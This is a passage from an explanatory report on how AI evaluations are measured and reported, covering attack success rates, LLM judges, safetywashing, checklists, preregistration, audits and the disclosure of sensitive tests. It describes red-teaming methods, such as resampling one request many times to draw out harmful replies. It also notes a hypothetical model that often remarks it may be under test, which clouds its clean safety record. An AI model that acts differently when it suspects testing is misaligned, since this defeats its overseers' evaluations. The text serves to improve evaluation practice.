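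The real rate could also be higher than the tested one. If the test scenarios leave out a situation that users often meet, even a million clean runs give no upper bound on how often the model misbehaves there. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

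### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack got the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each rate validly measures its own quantity.

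The main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the 31% rate got one response for each request. The other sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to select the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 is 98%. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is better.

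Sending the same request many times is itself a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that was judged harmful. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge. A developer concerned about persistent attackers may well want the rate for 50 attempts, but should compare it only with other rates for 50 attempts.

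The requests may not measure harm either. One of the 160 is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may be helpful rather than unsafe.

A judge can make equally safe models appear to differ, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge grades 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, it detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Evaluators should therefore report the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each model.

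Benchmarks such as HarmBench remove some of these differences by using one judge for everyone, which makes scores more consistent. But a shared judge doesn't settle what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that people can judge the same content differently across languages and cultures.

### Do safety benchmarks mostly measure capability?

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a higher score is poor evidence that the developer did anything extra for safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score for each chat model, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the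 other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy test | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on all five safety benchmarks, so the more capable models tended to do worse on the last two. The average correlation among the capability benchmarks was 0.68, lower than the correlations between the first three safety benchmarks and capability.

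Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge tend to correlate with capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they advise measuring the correlation instead of guessing. Even the choice of formula can determine how strongly a measure correlates with capability. Two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, both computed on MMLU, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy.

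A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and users benefit from that. But the developer shouldn't present the improvement as separate progress on safety.

These models are now old, and later results are less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment across 21 models, and −0.16 after the panel grew to 40. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.7 to 0 and −0.5 to 0.2), so chance could explain the change. The paper also found that safety differed between developers even among models with similar capability, which a capability score alone would not show.

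Safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing, either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tended to rank models alike, while those for the same safety concept often didn't. This may be because a concept such as harmfulness has several parts, so it doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly designed. But it is a reason to report each safety result separately instead of averaging them into one score.

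### Both results side by side

Separate results still belong on the same page, because readers have to weigh them against each other. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting form with separate blocks for capability and safety. Its sample card for OLMo 2 7B lists nine capability results and one safety result, and its card for Qwen3 4B lists eleven capability results and no safety results. An empty safety block is easier to notice than a test missing from an average.

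For the invented comparison, the evaluators could publish this table.

| | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: average score on 120 tasks | 62% (54.8% to 69.2%) | 55% (47.8% to 62.2%) | A leads by 7 points (−1.1 to 15.1) |
| Safety: scenarios flagged, out of 200 | 6, or 3.0% (1.1% to 6.4%) | 0 (0% to 1.8%) | Exact paired test, *p* = 0.03 |
| Wrote that it might be in a test | 50 of 200 | 120 of 200 | B's clean record is harder to interpret |

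The intervals for the two capability scores assume that tasks are independent, while the interval for A's lead accounts for the task families. The safety intervals assume that the judge's flags are correct.

These figures describe what happened in the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims like these from normative ones, such as "this model is safe enough to release". Evaluators who make a normative claim should state the standard it depends on. A buyer who accepts a misconduct rate of up to 5% in scenarios like these could choose B, but not A, whose interval reaches 6.4%. With a limit of 1%, neither model has enough runs without misconduct to qualify.

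If a leaderboard must have a single ranking, it should show the weights, the weight at which the order changes, and the uncertainty in the combined score. A and B change places at a safety weight of 70%. With equal weights, A's combined lead of two points would disappear if its true capability lead were three points instead of seven, and three is well inside the interval.

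## Which checklists exist, and do evaluators follow them?

Since 2025, governments and researchers have published at least seven documents on how to run or report an AI evaluation. Nearly all of them are voluntary, and audits show that most published results lack some of the information needed to rerun the evaluation.

### The main instruments

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) and took comments until the end of March. Adoption is voluntary. No final version seems to have appeared, and the International Network's guide, issued in July, still refers readers to the draft. The NIST centre behind it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon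 Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October 6. It is broader and gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of any kind of AI system.

The International Network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The guide doesn't cover building a benchmark, interpreting the results, red-teaming or propensity evaluations.

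Academic researchers have proposed several more checklists. STREAM, a standard from 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, mainly chemistry and biology benchmarks. It concerns the quality of the report, so a poor test could still meet the standard if the developer described it fully.

Two other proposals have almost the same name. EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, is a short form that a developer fills in for one model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that collects results from many sources, flags what is missing from each, and records exactly what each score refers to. In one example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 attributed to the maths benchmark MATH was actually for one part of a smaller version, MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

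VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor for papers that test a named language model on an applied task, such as diagnosis. Medicine already has checklists for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI, but they don't cover this simpler and more common kind of study. VERSIO-AI is still a candidate specification. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce it, and funders to require it for grants and provide access to the models.

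The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most legal weight. As the International Network notes, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, so providers that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Article 55 requires evaluation against standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

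| Instrument | Issued by | What it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | NIST | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | No |
| *Best Practice* | International Network | Automated tests by third parties, mostly of capability | No |
| STREAM | Researchers | Reports of dangerous-capability tests | No |
| EvalCards | Dhar and colleagues | One model's capability and safety results | No |
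| Evaluation Cards | Reuel and colleagues | Published results from many sources | No |
| VERSIO-AI | Gringras and Salahshoor | Papers that test a named model on an applied task | Only if a journal or funder requires it |
| EU Code of Practice | European Union | General-purpose models, with a chapter on systemic risk | Only on developers that sign, but the AI Act binds the others too |

### What they ask for

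The next table compares the International Network's guide, the EvalCards form and the four signals that the Evaluation Cards database computes for each result: reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability.

| Practice | International Network's guide | EvalCards form | Evaluation Cards' signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded grading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No signal of its own |
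| Random order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No signal of its own |
| Intervals | Yes | No column in the sample cards | No signal of its own |
| Run records | Full logs, versions, code and settings | Metric and prompting method, with prompts available | Flags missing prompts and settings |
| Provenance labels | The purpose of each run, but not the origin of each output | Not mentioned | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score |
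| Separate safety results | Propensity evaluations are out of scope | Yes, in their own block | No signal of its own |

An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the International Network's guide and still use a judge that sees the model's name on each answer. This gap may exist partly because programs grade many capability benchmarks, and a program that runs tests gives the same result whoever wrote the code. But the guide also covers LLM judges, and names and order can bias their scores. It does recommend checking the grader for bias and validating it against people, which could reveal the problem after it has affected the scores. The guidelines for randomised trials of AI assistance are stricter and cover both blinding and order.

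NIST's draft is closer to the International Network's guide than to the forms. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing transcripts and the results for each item.

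The Princeton team wants the final version to go further and make transcripts a prerequisite for safety evaluations of agents. When the team analysed transcripts from τ-bench, a customer-service test, it found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in every model. Nobody could have learned this from the accuracy scores. The team also asks evaluators to state whether a claim is about a model that assists a person or one that acts alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for a model acting alone.

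### Preregistration

Evaluators preregister a study by writing down their plan and lodging a dated copy that they can't alter, before they test the model. Without a plan, they can choose the analysis after seeing which one gives the result they hoped for. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the evaluators try five defensible analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate. If the analyses' errors were independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant difference would be

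$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be above 5%.

The International Network calls preregistration best practice. In its version, a team documents, reviews and approves both the experiments and draft reports of the results before it starts setting up the model for testing. The drafts contain tables with no numbers in them, so if someone later drops a disappointing result, the final report will be missing a row that was in the draft.

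For the invented comparison, the plan could fix the following.

| Decision | What the plan states |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether A and B differ in generalised accuracy on tasks like these |
| Models and conditions | Exact versions, one harness, the same reasoning effort, five trials per task |
| Tasks | 120 tasks in 30 families, none of them used for tuning |
| Grading | Grader version, criteria, blinding procedure and order |
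| Main analysis | Paired difference, clustered by family, with a 95% interval |
| Failed requests | Two retries, after which the trial counts as a failure |
| Cheating | Counts as a failure, with the other scoring rules shown alongside |
| Stopping | No tasks or trials added after anyone has seen the scores |

Evaluators can't know in advance which prompt will work best or where the harness will crash, so their plan should set a budget for debugging and tuning on separate tasks. The International Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until the set-up works, and documenting each change.

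After the final run has started, any change needs a dated amendment that gives the reason and states whether anyone had already seen scores. Suppose the evaluators learn that a provider outage caused some of Model B's trials to time out. They should first publish the planned result, which counts those trials as failures, and then publish the result without those trials, along with the evidence of the outage. They can also run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them exploratory.

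Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered *Frontier Lag*, their audit of papers that test outdated models. The paper reports that two of its three confirmatory hypotheses held up and the third didn't. Readers can check the registered plan, so they can be more confident that the researchers didn't drop other failed hypotheses. The plan also included the decision to name six papers as good examples and none as bad ones.

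Registering a bad plan doesn't improve it. An evaluator could also run the test privately, see the result and then register a plan to match. Dated logs from the model's provider would make that harder to hide. Confidential test material is less of an obstacle to registration, because evaluators can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan (a short code computed from the file) and release the file later. If they had changed even one word, the code would no longer match.

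*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a preregistration and reporting protocol designed for AI evaluations. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, but that doesn't make the protocol an official requirement. Preregistration also fills a gap in the Evaluation Cards database, which Reuel and colleagues built mainly from published records. Those records often omit decisions such as running a pilot or changing the protocol halfway through, so the team leaves these to preregistration systems.

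### What the audits found

In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards in 2026 to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, they found that 96.5% lacked at least one of a minimal set of details for a rerun, such as prompting and generation settings. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they ask for.

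The 96.5% is a strict measure, because a record missing one detail counts the same as an empty one. Some of the gaps may be harmless. For example, several reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so there may be nothing to report. A setting missing from the database could also still appear in a PDF, so the finding doesn't prove that evaluators disclosed nothing. It still matters, because a reader comparing scores across sources would have to find that PDF first.

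Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the fields and the outsiders' records contained 16.6%. Part of this gap is probably due to the tools. The database can import records from common evaluation packages, which save settings automatically, whereas a developer's announcement may contain only a table of scores.

Independent checks were rare too. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Among results that several organisations had reported, 51.9% differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Errors that large may be less common among the unchecked scores, because organisations may be more likely to retest a score they doubt. Different settings, rather than errors, could also explain many of the differences, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings.

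Academic papers also leave out important settings. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. The share was 2.2% for abstracts, but the full-text figure is more concerning because abstracts have little room for settings.

Dhar and colleagues had the same problem when they filled in their own form. On their card for Qwen3 4B, the one model they chose as an illustration, six of the eleven capability results have no metric, so a reader sees a score of 84.8 on MATH-500 but not how it was computed.

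There is less evidence on intervals and graders. For intervals, there is little beyond Arawjo's look at a few published charts. For graders, Vishwarupe and colleagues list missing scoring criteria and missing instructions for raters as typical gaps in safety claims, but this is their judgement of common practice, not a count.

### Do checklists change practice?

It is hard to find good evidence that checklists make results more reproducible. Vishwarupe and colleagues credit the checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 with raising the baseline for sharing code and data, and say that three other large conferences, ICML, ICLR and ACL, later adopted NeurIPS's norms. Their adoption shows that organisers thought the approach worthwhile. To show that it made results more reproducible, someone would have to rerun papers from before and after the change and compare them with papers from a conference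 that had no checklist.

Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that evaluators haven't widely adopted such forms, because filling them in takes effort and repeats work already done for model cards (the documents developers publish with a model). Advice is plentiful, though, as their review of 52 papers on evaluation practice produced 730 separate recommendations.

The broad trend isn't encouraging either. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over two releases, Gringras and Salahshoor note, even as researchers kept proposing new reporting forms. But the index covers much more than evaluations, and the fall may partly reflect changes in the companies and criteria. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a smaller drop, of nine points in a year, for a weighted average of flagship developers.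 We can't tell from either figure what would have happened without the forms.

A checklist answer can also be accurate without showing that a study can be reproduced. The answer to "Is the code available?" would probably have been yes for all 18 of the software-engineering articles that Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce, although 13 were too incomplete to run. Asking for a command that regenerates the main table, and having someone run it, would have caught most of the 13 failures.

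Reuel and colleagues' database automatically fills in its cards from existing sources, so evaluators don't need to complete another form, and a partly filled card is still useful. A language model writes the benchmark descriptions, and errors could get past the factual consistency check that follows. More importantly, the software can only collect what someone recorded. By showing which settings are missing, it can embarrass evaluators who didn't report them, and this might be its main effect.

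### What if the test material has to stay secret?

In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim has larger consequences. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the opposite happens with safety claims about the most capable models, and call this an "evidential inversion". A score on a standard image benchmark comes with code and fixed test data, while the claim that a model poses no serious weapons risk may come with only a few paragraphs of prose. Even when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, key sections were redacted.

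One proposal is for NeurIPS to require a claim inventory from any paper that asserts a frontier model is safe enough or adequately protected. If Model B were a frontier model, a paper citing its clean record in 200 scenarios as evidence that it is safe to release would need such an inventory. For each claim, the researchers would state its scope, the material needed to check it, the sources of uncertainty and one of three levels of disclosure. They would have to make weaker claims when outsiders could check less.

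| Level | When it applies | What the researchers disclose | What B's record could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring criteria, data or a stand-in for it, model version, and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary empirical claim |
| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong claim with stated limits |
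| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for withholding the rest | Background only, and no argument for release |

Access doesn't make up for weak data, and even with every transcript public, 200 clean runs are too few to rule out rare misconduct.

The ACM already separates material that is publicly available from material that reviewers have seen or validated, so NeurIPS would be extending an existing idea. The proposal's reach is limited, though, because developers usually publish their release decisions in system cards on their own websites, and no conference reviews those cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that system cards cite NeurIPS research and that governments treat peer-reviewed work as evidence, but these give the conference only indirect influence.

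#### Dangerous material

Publishing a test can be dangerous, since a good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain some of the instructions. Publication can also spoil even harmless tasks for later tests. The controlled level addresses most of these concerns, and researchers can also publish a safer stand-in for the data. But readers then have to trust the panel, and each extra reviewer could leak the material.

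A drawback of the restricted level is that the most dangerous tests, which may also be the most thorough, would carry the least weight in print. The rule is still sensible for a conference, because its readers can't tell a careful secret test from a careless one. A government institute that has seen the test could reasonably give it more weight.

Researchers might also choose whichever level suits them, for instance by calling a test too sensitive for anyone to inspect. Under the proposal, ordinary reviewers would check whether the level fits the claim, and the confidential panel could overrule researchers who asked for more secrecy than their material needed.

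#### Small evaluators

A university group can't afford everything that a large developer can. The International Network says it is an open question which of its recommendations such evaluators should prioritise, and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Dhar and colleagues think a reporting form shouldn't require anyone to run evaluations that need excessive computing power.

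Evaluators can avoid much of the cost. Packages such as Inspect and Moonshot log runs automatically, and removing model names, shuffling answers or writing down a plan costs almost nothing. New task families, repeated agent runs and expert labels do cost money. An evaluator who can't pay for them can apply the same principle as the three levels and claim less, for example by reporting benchmark accuracy for two named models without generalising to other models.

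#### Reviewers

Conference reviewers are mostly unpaid, and few could assess a biological weapons test even if they were allowed to see it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore ask ordinary reviewers only to compare the inventory with the paper's claims, while specialists at approved secure sites would inspect the sensitive material. The requirements would be phased in, with mild sanctions before severe ones.

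This only moves the burden, because somebody has to staff and pay for those sites. The number of papers could also be large, since the rule would cover models above a threshold of training compute, and smaller ones if the paper reports any test of abilities such as autonomous hacking, whatever the result. Software could do the routine part by flagging missing versions and settings before a paper reaches a reviewer, as Reuel and colleagues already do for published scores. People would still have to judge whether the evidence justifies the words "safe enough".
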